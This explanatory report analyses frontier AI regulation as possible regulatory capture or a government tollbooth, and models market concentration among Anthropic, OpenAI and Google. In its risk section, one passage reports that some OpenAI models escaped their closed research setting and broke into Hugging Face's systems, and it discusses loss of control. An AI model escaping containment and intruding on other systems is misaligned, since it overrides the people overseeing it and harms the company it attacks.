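# Frontier AI regulation as market protection and as a source of government revenue and surveillance

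## The two arguments and the ideas they rest on

Frontier AI regulation consists of the laws, orders and official requests that govern who may build the most capable AI models, what tests the models must pass and who may use them. The usual justification is safety, but restricting a powerful model also shifts money and influence, and people disagree about whether these go to the public, the companies that already sell such models, or the government that imposes the restriction. One argument is that leading AI developers gain from the rules and may seek them for that reason. The other is that governments can use their control over access to powerful AI to collect money or information.

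The argument about developers was central to a public quarrel in August 2026. David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, accused Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, of "regulatory capture", meaning that Amodei was using fear of AI to win rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and favour smaller competitors, and that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*).

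### The developers and the risks

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. In December 2026 the leading ones are Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google, which makes Gemini. In May, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) named the same three as the dominant builders in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, puts third-quarter revenue at $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI. The three companies' best models differ little in quality. In early November, Google's led Anthropic's by 60 points to 59 on one of the rankings tracked by Souissi (2026) in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*.

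Governments' main worries about these models are cyberattack, biological misuse and loss of control. The evidence is strongest for cyberattack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and reports that criminals and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI. In August 2026 OpenAI said its Astra model, then unreleased, posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under the company's own safety framework.

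The evidence on biology is less direct. Several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a more recent expert warning that improvements in AI pathogen design are reducing the expertise needed for misuse.

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The 2026 safety report, whose evidence stops in December 2025, concluded that systems of the time were not capable of this. Kahn reports that seven months later, some of OpenAI's models escaped the closed setting where researchers were running them and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The incident fell well short of a permanent loss of control, but it makes the report's conclusion less reassuring.

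### Costs, barriers, rents and permissions

A fixed cost does not depend on how much a firm sells, while a marginal cost is the cost of serving one more customer. A newspaper pays its reporters the same whether it prints a thousand copies or a million, but it pays for paper and ink on every copy. AI has high fixed costs and low marginal costs. By the end of 2025, developing a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), notes that answering one more query costs little. The average cost per user therefore falls as the number of users grows. A development cost of $1 billion works out to $1,000 per user with a million users and $10 per user with a hundred million.

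An incumbent is a firm already selling in a market, and an entrant is a firm trying to start. Economists have never agreed on what counts as a barrier to entry. McAfee and Mialon (2004), in *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis*, trace the disagreement to Joe Bain and George Stigler. Bain counted any advantage that lets established sellers keep prices above the competitive level without attracting new firms. Stigler counted only costs that entrants must bear and incumbents do not. The cost of training an AI model can be a barrier under Bain's definition, but it is not one under Stigler's, however large it grows, because every developer has to pay it.

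Schmalensee (2004), in *Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry*, adds that a high fixed cost shields incumbents only if it is also sunk, meaning that a firm that quits cannot get the money back. A failed AI developer can resell its chips but not the computing time it spent on training. As a broad working definition, a barrier to entry is a cost or legal obstacle that entrants face and that incumbents either do not face or have already overcome. An expensive test required only of new firms would be a clear example.

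Economists define rent as income above what it takes to keep a firm or person in an activity. Suppose the law allows a town one pharmacy. If the owner would stay in business for $80,000 a year and makes $200,000, the other $120,000 is rent. A firm can also earn rent by having a better product, so high profits at an AI company do not by themselves indicate that a rule is protecting it from competitors.

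A licence is official permission without which an activity is illegal. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline business, approved no new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline) in 40 years, according to The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026). Access control is broader and includes any rule or request that decides who may use a model, when and on what terms. For example, Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that the White House asked OpenAI in June 2026 to release its GPT-5.6 model in stages. No law required a licence. An executive order earlier that month had explicitly said it was not intended to create one, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). If firms wait for official consent anyway, the result is de facto licensing.

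### The argument about firms

The argument that incumbents benefit from frontier AI regulation, and want it, runs as follows.

1. Frontier AI has high fixed costs.
2. Few firms can bear them.
3. Regulation adds further costs, which weigh more on entrants than on incumbents.
4. Incumbents therefore gain from regulation.
5. Incumbents therefore seek such regulation.

The claims about cost are the least controversial. Amodei himself accepts that AI's need for computing power tends to concentrate economic power, though he denies that only one or a few companies will be left. But *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists lower running costs, smaller models, rented computing and open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download and run) as reducing some barriers.

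The third premise matters much more. Suppose every developer must pay for an audit that costs $50 million a year. That is half the revenue of an entrant with $100 million in annual sales, but less than 0.1% of the revenue of a company selling at Anthropic's third-quarter pace. If the law exempts small firms, the entrant pays nothing and the premise fails, at least for a while. Amodei says that many of the rules Anthropic has favoured contain such exemptions, some based on revenue and others on training spending. An exemption based on revenue lasts until the entrant succeeds in the market, whereas one based on training spending ends as soon as the entrant tries to build a frontier model and so becomes a serious competitor.

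Even a rule that hurts entrants more than incumbents may leave incumbents worse off, because they also pay for compliance and lose sales while waiting for a model to be approved. They benefit only if weaker competition is worth more to them than those costs and lost sales. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the June restrictions "hugely bearish" for investors, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that any control on frontier models benefits the companies that make them.

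The last step in the argument is the claim that incumbents seek the rules that benefit them. Showing that they benefit does not prove this, because a company can profit from a rule that it opposed or never thought about.

### The argument about governments

The parallel argument about governments has four steps.

1. Control over access to powerful AI has value.
2. Officials who hold that control can exchange it for money or information.
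3. A few sellers are easier to charge and to watch than many.
4. Governments therefore favour such control.

Access to frontier models is clearly valuable. After the United States temporarily restricted one of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the British government began to assess what losing frontier models would cost the country's businesses and consumers, according to a Financial Times story that Kahn summarises. Developers want permission to sell and foreign buyers want assurance that the supply will continue, so officials who can grant either can ask for something in return.

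The potential for an exchange between officials and companies is clearest where officials have wide discretion. Evans (2026), in *5 July 2026*, concluded from the June restrictions that access to the best American models depended on "the whim of whoever's on top in the White House this week". He also relayed a report that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had suggested giving the US government a stake in the company to clear political obstacles. Such an offer is some evidence that the company thinks an exchange is possible, but not that officials imposed the restrictions to get one.

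"Money" can mean a fee that pays for safety testing, a levy that goes to the treasury or a favour to a particular politician. All three count as payment for access, but only the favour is plainly corrupt. A regulator also has to learn about a model to test it for dangerous capabilities, so any serious safety rule involves collecting some information. This becomes worrying when the regulator collects more than the rule's purpose requires.

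The claim about small numbers is plausible, because an agency can deal with three companies by telephone but can do very little about an open-weight model after thousands of people have downloaded it. But three very large companies can bargain harder than three hundred small ones, and may end up with more influence over the agency than it has over them. The conclusion also overlooks disagreements within a government. Security agencies, finance ministries and elected politicians want different things from AI, and Sacks spoke out against the June restrictions although he had recently held office in the administration that imposed them.

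The arguments about firms and governments are compatible in one respect, because a rule that keeps out competitors raises incumbents' profits, which a government can then tax or bargain over. But the arguments conflict over who keeps the money. If officials take most of it, incumbents have little reason to want the rule.

### Three explanations of regulation

Both arguments apply to AI a much older debate about why governments regulate. *The Regulation of Entry* (Djankov, La Porta and colleagues, 2002) sets out three answers.

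The public interest view, traced to the economist Arthur Pigou, holds that regulation corrects market failures. The usual example is an externality, a harm to people outside the transaction, such as pollution. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) make this case for AI in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argue that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in use, and that models can spread quickly beyond anyone's control. A developer that releases a dangerous model does not bear most of the damage, so it will tend to take too little care. The remedies they consider range from safety standards and reporting duties to licences.

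The capture view, which economists associate with Stigler, is that an industry obtains its own regulation, which mainly serves that industry. A handful of firms can organise and follow the details of a rule more easily than millions of scattered consumers can. On this view, entry rules exist to keep competitors out, and the airline board's 40 years without a new trunk carrier are the expected result.

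The third answer, the tollbooth view, is that politicians and bureaucrats create permits because the power to refuse them lets officials collect contributions, votes or bribes for granting them. This can happen even when the regulated industry ends up worse off. Djankov and colleagues compare the government to a part-owner of the regulated firm, but say the arrangement is usually wasteful because every town along a road may put up its own tollbooth, and toll collectors may block other routes to force traffic onto theirs. If the analogy holds for AI, a ban on open-weight models would be one way to block another route.

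To choose between the three views, the same researchers counted the steps a new business had to complete in each of 85 countries in 1999. The number ranged from 2 in Canada to 21 in the Dominican Republic. Countries with stricter entry rules had much more corruption, but they did not have better products, less pollution or better health. More representative governments also regulated entry less, even after allowing for income. The researchers took these findings as support for the tollbooth view.

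The result applies only weakly to frontier AI. The study covered an ordinary small company with 5 to 50 employees, exempt from industry-specific rules, so it provides no evidence about safety regulation of a dangerous technology. The researchers also concede that corruption might be an unintended result of well-meant rules. The study does establish that the tollbooth view should be considered alongside the other two.

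### Effect and motive

Who gains from a rule and why the rule exists are separate questions. Stigler thought analysts should infer a regulation's intended effects from its actual effects. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject this and quote the economist Roger Noll, who observed that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

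One of Carpenter and Moss's examples is the American limits on cotton dust in workplaces. Once large firms had paid to comply, they stopped asking for changes, and the economist W. Kip Viscusi inferred that they had come to value the limits as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss think he may be right but has not shown it. Inertia, a political system that makes any law hard to change, or wide public support could also explain why the limits stayed in place.

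Carpenter and Moss define capture by intent as well as result, as an industry's deliberate and repeated turning of regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone alleging capture must therefore provide an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, evidence that policy moved away from it towards the industry, and evidence that the industry intended this shift and did enough to cause a good part of it. Carpenter and Moss admit that this demanding standard will miss some real cases, but they accept this because they think false diagnoses are far more common.

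The dispute over open-weight models shows how hard it is to get evidence of intent. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out that companies with closed models stand to benefit from scrutiny of open ones, but that benefit doesn't establish their intent. Amodei's stated reason is that a developer cannot revoke access or update safeguards once the parameters are public, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes much the same point. A company could both believe the safety argument and profit from it. Distinguishing the motives would require evidence such as internal documents or a case where safety and the company's commercial interest conflicted.

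A self-interested motive does not make a rule harmful. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when industry influence reduces the benefits of a regulation but the public is still better off than with no regulation, and strong when the public would do better to abolish or completely replace it. By their definitions, even a rule written entirely to suit an industry can be weak capture. Kahn gives the example of food safety rules. Big restaurant chains probably cope with them more easily than small restaurants do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and their customers are better off with the rules. Capture can therefore be a reason to keep a rule but change who writes it and how. Noah (2026) takes roughly this position in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, which supports regulating AI but opposes leaving the job to Anthropic and OpenAI.

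## How high fixed costs limit the number of developers

The argument that leading developers gain from regulation starts with costs that don't come from regulation. If training a frontier model is expensive enough, new rules will apply to a market that would have only a few developers even without them.

### Falling average cost and natural monopoly

Because average cost falls as sales grow, a large developer can undercut a small one. Suppose a developer spends $20 billion a year on training and research, plus $1 on computing for each unit of work its model does for a customer. If it sells 10 billion units, its average cost is $3 per unit. If it sells 40 billion, its average cost is $1.50. The larger seller can charge $2 and make a profit, while a rival with the same technology and a quarter of the customers loses $1 per unit at that price.

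Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more could. Water pipes are the standard example, because a second network under the same street adds cost without delivering more water. The market for the most capable AI models also tends toward natural monopoly, according to *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023). A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains once and then adapts to many tasks. Adapting it costs much less than training it, and the same model can plan a holiday and find errors in computer code, so the developer can spread the cost of training across many industries.

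Early developers also secure scarce inputs. A newcomer has to hire at least some of its researchers from the market leaders, and people rarely move to a company that is behind their current employer without a large raise. Big technology companies control most of the emails, searches and documents that make useful training data. Vipra and Korinek add that a single producer would avoid the duplicated expense of training several models for the same tasks, but would have the power to raise prices. They expected strong competition only behind the frontier, where costs are lower and many more engineers know how to build a system.

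A year later, the frontier itself looked competitive. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra 2024) reported that by November 2024, 16 developers had overtaken the original GPT-4, the OpenAI model that was clearly ahead when Korinek and Vipra wrote their first draft. Elon Musk's xAI had a model in the top three within 17 months of its founding. In a user's comparison, the highest-ranked model had only about a 58% chance of beating the fourth-ranked one. Korinek and Vipra kept their account of the costs but now wrote that these costs "may create a tendency" towards concentration in the future.

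The 16 developers that caught up with GPT-4 are weaker evidence against natural monopoly than they seem, because they had up to 20 months after its release in March 2023 to do so. xAI is a better counterexample because it reached the frontier of its day. Korinek and Vipra took its rise to mean that the market was open to anyone willing to spend enough. Whether the market is still open depends largely on how much a developer must now spend to reach the frontier.

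### What a frontier developer spends

The most often quoted training costs are out of date. Training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million by one estimate, and the computing for Google's Gemini Ultra, trained in 2023, cost about $130 million by another. Such estimates usually count only the final training run, not the trial runs before it. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that spending on computing for frontier systems had grown about 3.1-fold a year over 15 years. Projecting Gemini Ultra's cost forward at that rate gives about $3.8 billion for a 2026 model. That may well be too high, because the same projection gives $1.2 billion for 2025, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the cost of developing a leading system in the hundreds of millions.

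Anthropic published its accounts in autumn 2026 because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Sacra, a research firm that follows private companies, reports in its profile *Anthropic* that the company spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.4 billion a year earlier. It spent $9.9 billion of that in the third quarter alone. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, total operating expenses that quarter were $17.5 billion. That leaves about $7.7 billion for everything else, including staff. Some $2 billion of the remainder was an unusual charge for matching employees' charitable donations, and the gap between the company's reported loss and its adjusted profit implies roughly another $1 billion of pay in shares.

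The computing figure covers both training and serving customers, so only part of it is a fixed cost. As an illustration, if half of it went to training and research, the fixed part would be about $12.5 billion a year, excluding what Anthropic pays its researchers.

Future obligations are much larger. Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Sacra adds that $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and about half of the total before 2031. Anthropic signed for most of this years in advance partly because computing bought at short notice "currently costs significantly more". A newcomer that suppliers do not trust to pay for ten years would presumably have to pay the higher price.

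Our World in Data, a statistics website, reported in December 2026 that the computation used to train notable models had grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. The seven models estimated to have used the most computation in its data all came from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. About half of the notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones, so other companies may belong on the list.

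### How many firms the market can hold

A small economic model can show how many firms a market can support given costs like these. In the model, buyers spend a fixed total S on AI each year. Firms sell identical products, and each chooses how much to sell, taking the others' sales as given. Each firm pays c to serve each unit, plus a fixed cost F each year.

If the firms together sell Q units, the price must be S/Q, because buyers spend S in all. A firm that sells one more unit receives that price but also pushes the price down slightly on the q units it already sells, which costs it Sq/Q². It goes on expanding until the net gain from one more unit equals the cost of serving it:

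S/Q − Sq/Q² = c

With N identical firms, each sells q = Q/N. Substituting this in gives (S/Q)(1 − 1/N) = c, and since S/Q is the price:

price = cN/(N − 1)

The margin between price and unit cost is then 1/N of the price. Each firm earns S/N in revenue and keeps 1/N of that after unit costs, which leaves S/N² to cover its fixed cost, F. Firms enter as long as S/N² is at least F, so the number of firms in the market is the largest whole number that does not exceed √(S/F).

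The formulas apply only when there are two or more firms. If buyers spend S regardless of price, a single seller could sell almost nothing at an enormous price, which does not realistically describe any monopoly.

Setting S at $100 billion is realistic. *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) reports that the combined annualized revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI was about that much in July 2026, and the market has grown since.

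| Number of firms | Price | Sales per firm | Left to cover F, per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2c | $50 billion | $25 billion |
| 3 | 1.5c | $33.3 billion | $11.1 billion |
| 4 | 1.33c | $25 billion | $6.25 billion |
| 5 | 1.25c | $20 billion | $4 billion |
| 10 | 1.11c | $10 billion | $1 billion |

If the fixed cost F is $20 billion, the market holds two firms, each making a profit of $5 billion. A third would reduce each firm's earnings before the fixed cost to $11.1 billion, well below F. If F is $11 billion, there is room for three firms, but each makes only $0.11 billion, and a small extra cost, such as a compliance bill, would leave room for only two. If F is $8 billion, three firms each make $3.1 billion. A fourth would stay out because each of the four would then lose $1.75 billion a year. The three incumbents can keep their $3.1 billion each without colluding or any legal protection.

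The number of firms rises slowly as fixed costs fall, because F must drop to a quarter of its former level for the number to double. For ten firms to survive, F could be no more than $1 billion. The unit cost c does not affect the number of firms. Cheaper computing for customers' requests lowers the price they pay, but each firm still has S/N² to cover its fixed cost.

At the illustrative $12.5 billion for Anthropic, the market would support two firms if S is $100 billion and three if S is $150 billion. Estimates of both numbers are too rough to tell which result is more accurate, and the model is mainly useful for showing how the number of firms changes with costs.

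### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that firms compete by choosing quantities. Fiercer competition on price can leave fewer firms. If firms sold identical products and undercut each other, the price would fall to marginal cost, c, and none would recover any of its fixed cost, F. Even two firms could not both survive, and the market would end up as the monopoly that Vipra and Korinek described in 2023.

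Signs of this appeared in 2024, when Korinek and Vipra noted that, according to many observers, the leading developers' prices barely covered their running costs. By 2026 the pressure was still visible but not extreme. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, but revenue still rose by more than $5 billion.

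Real models also differ in quality. A developer with a better model earns more than S/N², and one with a worse model earns less. Three firms may therefore survive with very unequal profits, or the leader may be so far ahead that the third firm cannot cover its costs.

A firm that the formula would rule out can survive if investors cover its losses for years in the hope that the market will grow enough to have room for one more firm. For example, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. In Anthropic's case the growth came, with revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, compared with $2.5 billion a year earlier, by Sacra's figures. But investors will not wait forever, so their money can only delay the limit on the number of firms unless the market grows.

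Income from other businesses is a more lasting exception. Meta could give away its Llama models because its income comes from advertising, and Google can put Gemini into its search engine and office software. Neither company has to recover F from selling access to a model. This keeps more developers in the market than the formula predicts, but it also makes it harder for a company with nothing else to sell to compete.

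### Why a bigger market may not bring more developers

Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the whole market for generative AI was worth just $3 billion in 2023. If fixed costs stayed the same, growth to $100 billion would make room for nearly six times as many firms. But the three leading developers they named in 2023, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, still lead in December 2026.

*Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, a 1991 book by the economist John Sutton, explains why this can happen. Some fixed costs are exogenous, meaning that technology determines them, such as the price of the smallest workable factory. Others are endogenous, meaning that firms choose them. Firms spend on advertising or research to make buyers prefer their product, and they spend more when they stand to gain more.

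Suppose buyers in the example market pick whichever model gives them the most quality per dollar, and three equal firms each earn $11.1 billion before fixed costs. If one firm makes its model 10% better and the others don't improve theirs, its share of sales rises from 33.3% to 37.5%, and its earnings before fixed costs rise to $14.1 billion. The improvement is therefore worth up to about $3 billion a year to that firm, or nearly $6 billion in a market twice the size. The other two firms can make the same calculation, so all three spend more, their shares return to a third each, and F is higher for everyone, including any firm that wants to enter.

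In *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, Ford and Stern (2011) model how the number of firms changes with market size. Up to a critical market size, the number grows as √(S/F), where S is market size and F is fixed cost. Beyond it, firms start to compete on quality, and their number slowly falls even as the market grows. Their equations imply a ceiling on the number of firms, which depends on how steeply the cost of quality rises. If doubling quality takes four times the spending, a very large market holds only two firms. If it takes sixteen times the spending, the market holds three, because firms gain less by trying to outspend each other.

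This steepness is hard to measure for AI. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the computing used to train a model and its performance. But "quality" in Sutton's sense is what buyers will pay for, and scaling laws don't show how much more a hospital or a software company would pay for a slightly more accurate model.

Other industries fit the theory fairly well. Sutton examined twenty food and drink markets in six countries. *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?* (Robinson and Chiang, 1996) later compared a range of industries and supported most of his predictions, including that growth opens up a market more slowly where firms compete through research or advertising. The grocery business may be the closest parallel to AI. Ellickson's *Does Sutton apply to supermarkets?* divided nearly all of the United States into 51 local markets and found that four to six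 firms made most of the sales in each, regardless of its size. Bigger markets had more firms, but the extra ones were a fringe of low-quality stores. AI has a similar fringe of cheaper and less capable models.

Anthropic's finances allow a rough test of Sutton's argument in AI. Between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, its revenue grew 13-fold and its spending on computing and infrastructure grew about fourfold. Spending rose steeply with the market, as Sutton would expect, but by much less than revenue. If fixed costs followed that pattern everywhere, growth would eventually make room for more firms. In the third quarter of 2026, however, computing costs rose by more than three-quarters from the second quarter, while revenue rose by 47%. According to Sacra, Anthropic attributed its thinner margin that quarter mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term computing,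 which could reflect a shortage of capacity as much as competition on quality.

This is weak evidence in either direction. It comes from one company, and part of the computing bill rises because more customers use the product. Spending on training also grew quickly for more than a decade when there was hardly any revenue to compete for. Sutton's theory can explain this growth if developers were responding to the market they expected, but nobody can observe those expectations, so the explanation is hard to refute.

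A market with few firms is not necessarily bad for buyers. In Ford and Stern's simulation, quality per dollar keeps rising after the number of firms starts to fall, because the product improves faster than its price rises. Their measure counts only quality and price, so it leaves out, for example, the risk to a country whose hospitals and banks all depend on the same two suppliers.

### What makes entry cheaper

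Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the price of AI at a given level of ability has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, on tests of mathematics, science and games. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) notes that this is the cost of running a model that reaches a set standard, so it is closer to c than to F. In the example market, a lower c brings in no new firms.

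It may also help entrants by greatly weakening the escalation that Sutton described. When last year's best performance costs a thirteenth as much, more buyers may decide it is good enough for them. If many do, developers have less reason to keep raising their training budgets.

Cheaper chips reduce the cost of training, but frontier developers have so far used the savings to train bigger models. According to Korinek and Vipra, training computation grew 4.1-fold a year and spending on it grew 3.1-fold, even though chips were improving.

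Distillation reduces the fixed cost more directly. A developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, and so gets part of the benefit of the other company's research without paying for it. Vipra and Korinek mention an early case, the open model Alpaca, which was trained on the outputs of closed models. Distillation lets a follower narrow the gap at low cost, but it is less useful for overtaking the leader, since the follower is learning from what the leader's model can already do. It also reduces what the leader can earn from its research, which over time could weaken the incentive to fund that research.

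An entrant can avoid the most expensive stage of training by starting from an open-weight model. Sacra gives the example of Cursor, a coding tool whose specialised model, Composer 2.5, is built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Building on an open model greatly lowers the cost of entering the market for coding tools, but it depends on someone else continuing to pay for the original model and release it.

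Published research once did even more to spread the technology. Google researchers described the Transformer, the design that underlies today's language models, in a public paper in 2017, and OpenAI was the first to succeed commercially with it. Developers have since become less open. OpenAI withheld the size and design of GPT-4, citing competition and safety, and Google withheld the same details for one of its models. Knowledge still spreads when people change jobs or start companies, as former OpenAI employees did when they founded Anthropic.

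As Schmalensee points out, a fixed cost protects incumbents only if a firm that quits cannot get the money back. Renting computing power can therefore weaken that protection, because a developer that rents by the month can stop paying if the business fails, whereas one that builds a data centre has to find a buyer for it. However, the supplier may also be a competitor. Google is one of Anthropic's largest suppliers of computing power, with a hosting commitment of at least $121 billion according to Sacra, while its Gemini models compete with Claude for the same customers. Google has also invested in Anthropic, which gives it a reason to want Anthropic to do well.

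All of these routes could become less useful if AI does more of the work of building AI. Vipra and Korinek warned in 2023 that if models learned to improve themselves, the advantage of being first could last. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that such self-improvement is the core of the company's business plan, and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. A developer with self-improving models could use its best model to design the next one before releasing either. Entrants would have no outputs to distil and no model to rent, and would have to pay the old price for the same research.

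## Whether frontier AI is a duopoly

In July 2026 David Sacks said that the leading closed labs, which sell access to their models but keep the parameters private, were "already a duopoly" in revenue from AI models. 华尔街见闻's *AI巨头喊放慢，是在跟美国政府讨价还价* summarises an interview in which he named the two as Anthropic and OpenAI. Pejic also describes a two-company contest, but between Anthropic and Google. Figures for consumer chatbots point to OpenAI and Google. Each pair leads in some part of the business, so whether frontier AI is a duopoly depends on how one defines the market.

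### Revenue from business customers

Anthropic and OpenAI together took in $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It is hard to say what Google's models earned because, as Pejic points out, Google sells much of its AI to companies as part of its office software and cloud services. If Google and all other developers together earned less than $6.75 billion from models that quarter, Anthropic and OpenAI had more than 80% of the revenue. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) puts Google Cloud's revenue for the quarter at $30.7 billion, so Google alone would have earned that much from models if they brought in 22% of its cloud revenue. But cloud revenue also includes storage and rented computing, some of it rented to Anthropic.

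Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates what companies spend on using models through an API (application programming interface), which lets a company's own software send requests to a model. The estimates are based partly on a survey of about 400 American business decision-makers. In September 2026 Anthropic had 55% of API spending, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. A year earlier the shares were 40%, 27% and 21%.

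Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the sellers' percentage shares. A single seller scores 10,000, two equal sellers score 5,000 and a hundred equal sellers score 100. The three largest shares in September 2026 contribute:

55² + 31² + 9² = 3,025 + 961 + 81 = 4,067

The remaining 5% of spending adds at most 25 points to the index, if one firm has all of it, so the index is about 4,070 to 4,090, up from between 2,770 and 2,910 a year earlier. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, any market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. That number fell from about three and a half to about two and a half.

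In the example market, each firm's margin over unit cost, as a fraction of its price, equals its share of sales, even when the shares are unequal. The average margin, weighted by sales, therefore equals the index divided by 10,000, so it would have risen from about 28% to 41% in a year. These figures come from the model, and actual margins may have moved quite differently.

Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic, so its figures warrant some caution. a16z, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, surveyed 100 large companies in January 2026 for *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* and found that OpenAI had about 56% of their spending. Menlo Ventures had put OpenAI at 27% only a few months before, so timing can't explain much of the difference, but the two firms may have counted different kinds of spending. Both found that one company had more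 than half of the market, but they disagree about which company it is.

Payment records avoid some of the problems of surveys. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses data from Ramp, a company that manages business spending. In October 2026, 44.8% of the businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. These are shares of customers, so they don't show how much each developer earned, but they are consistent with Menlo Ventures' finding that Anthropic is now ahead.

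### Chatbots, agents and the best models

OpenAI still leads among consumers, and Google is second. Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) cites estimates from the research firm Comscore for seven AI assistants in the United States. ChatGPT's share of prompts fell from 70% in January 2026 to 50% in June, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. Another firm, Graphite, counted visits instead of prompts. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had over 81% of visits to six chatbots in September.

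Neither estimate measures revenue. *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026) reports that about half of OpenAI's revenue, roughly $5 billion a quarter, comes from consumers. Google does not report revenue for the Gemini app, so outsiders cannot calculate the two firms' shares of consumer spending.

Companies that build AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, usually build them on an AI developer's platform. Marshall's *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (August 2026) found that 53 of 162 companies used OpenAI's as their main platform, 39 used Google's and 18 used Anthropic's. Anthropic leads in API spending but trails both of its main rivals on this measure.

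| What counts as the market | Largest two | Combined share | Index | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API spending by companies, September 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI | 86% | 4,070–4,090 | Menlo Ventures |
| Prompts to seven US assistants, June 2026 | OpenAI, Google | 80% | 3,480–3,800 | Rijo |
| Sessions on six chatbots, September 2026 | OpenAI alone | over 81% | at least 6,560 | EconoTimes |
| Main agent platform at 162 companies, August 2026 | OpenAI, Google | 57% | at least 1,770 | Marshall |

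At least four companies sell the most capable models, but by revenue the market is close to a duopoly. In October 2026 Meta released Muse Wonder, which Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, calls Meta's first model at the frontier alongside those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Among businesses on Ramp that month, 69.5% of spending went to Anthropic's Opus and Fable model families and OpenAI's Sol and Astra. Patience doubts that Meta can sell Muse Wonder easily, because it has no cloud business and no sales force for large companies.

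A much wider definition of the market would include everything companies spend on using AI, including applications that other firms build on the models. Menlo Ventures estimates this spending at $177 billion a year, of which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together receive 69%. That share is smaller than the top two companies' combined share of API spending, but it is up from 50% a year earlier.

### How many developers make a competitive offer

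The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, looked at the models developers offer rather than their sales. In July 2026 it called the market for AI models "highly oligopolistic", meaning that a few large firms dominate it, and attributed this to high entry costs. But it also found that between January 2024 and April 2026 the number of language model developers grew from 9 to 47, and the number of available models from 22 to 453.

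Many of those 47 developers may have few customers, so the OECD also counted the ones whose models were the best value. It scored each model's quality with a weighted index of common industry benchmarks. For each level of quality, it then found the model available that month with the lowest price per token (a short piece of text, such as a word or part of one). These models form a price-performance frontier. The number of developers on it rose from 2 to 8 in about three years, and models typically stayed there for only a few months.

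This frontier includes cheap, mediocre models as well as expensive, excellent ones, so the eight developers on it don't necessarily all have a model that can match Anthropic's best. The OECD also says that data on market shares are hard to obtain, so its count can't show whether buyers switch to the better offers. Its findings are compatible with Menlo Ventures' estimate that two developers receive most of the money.

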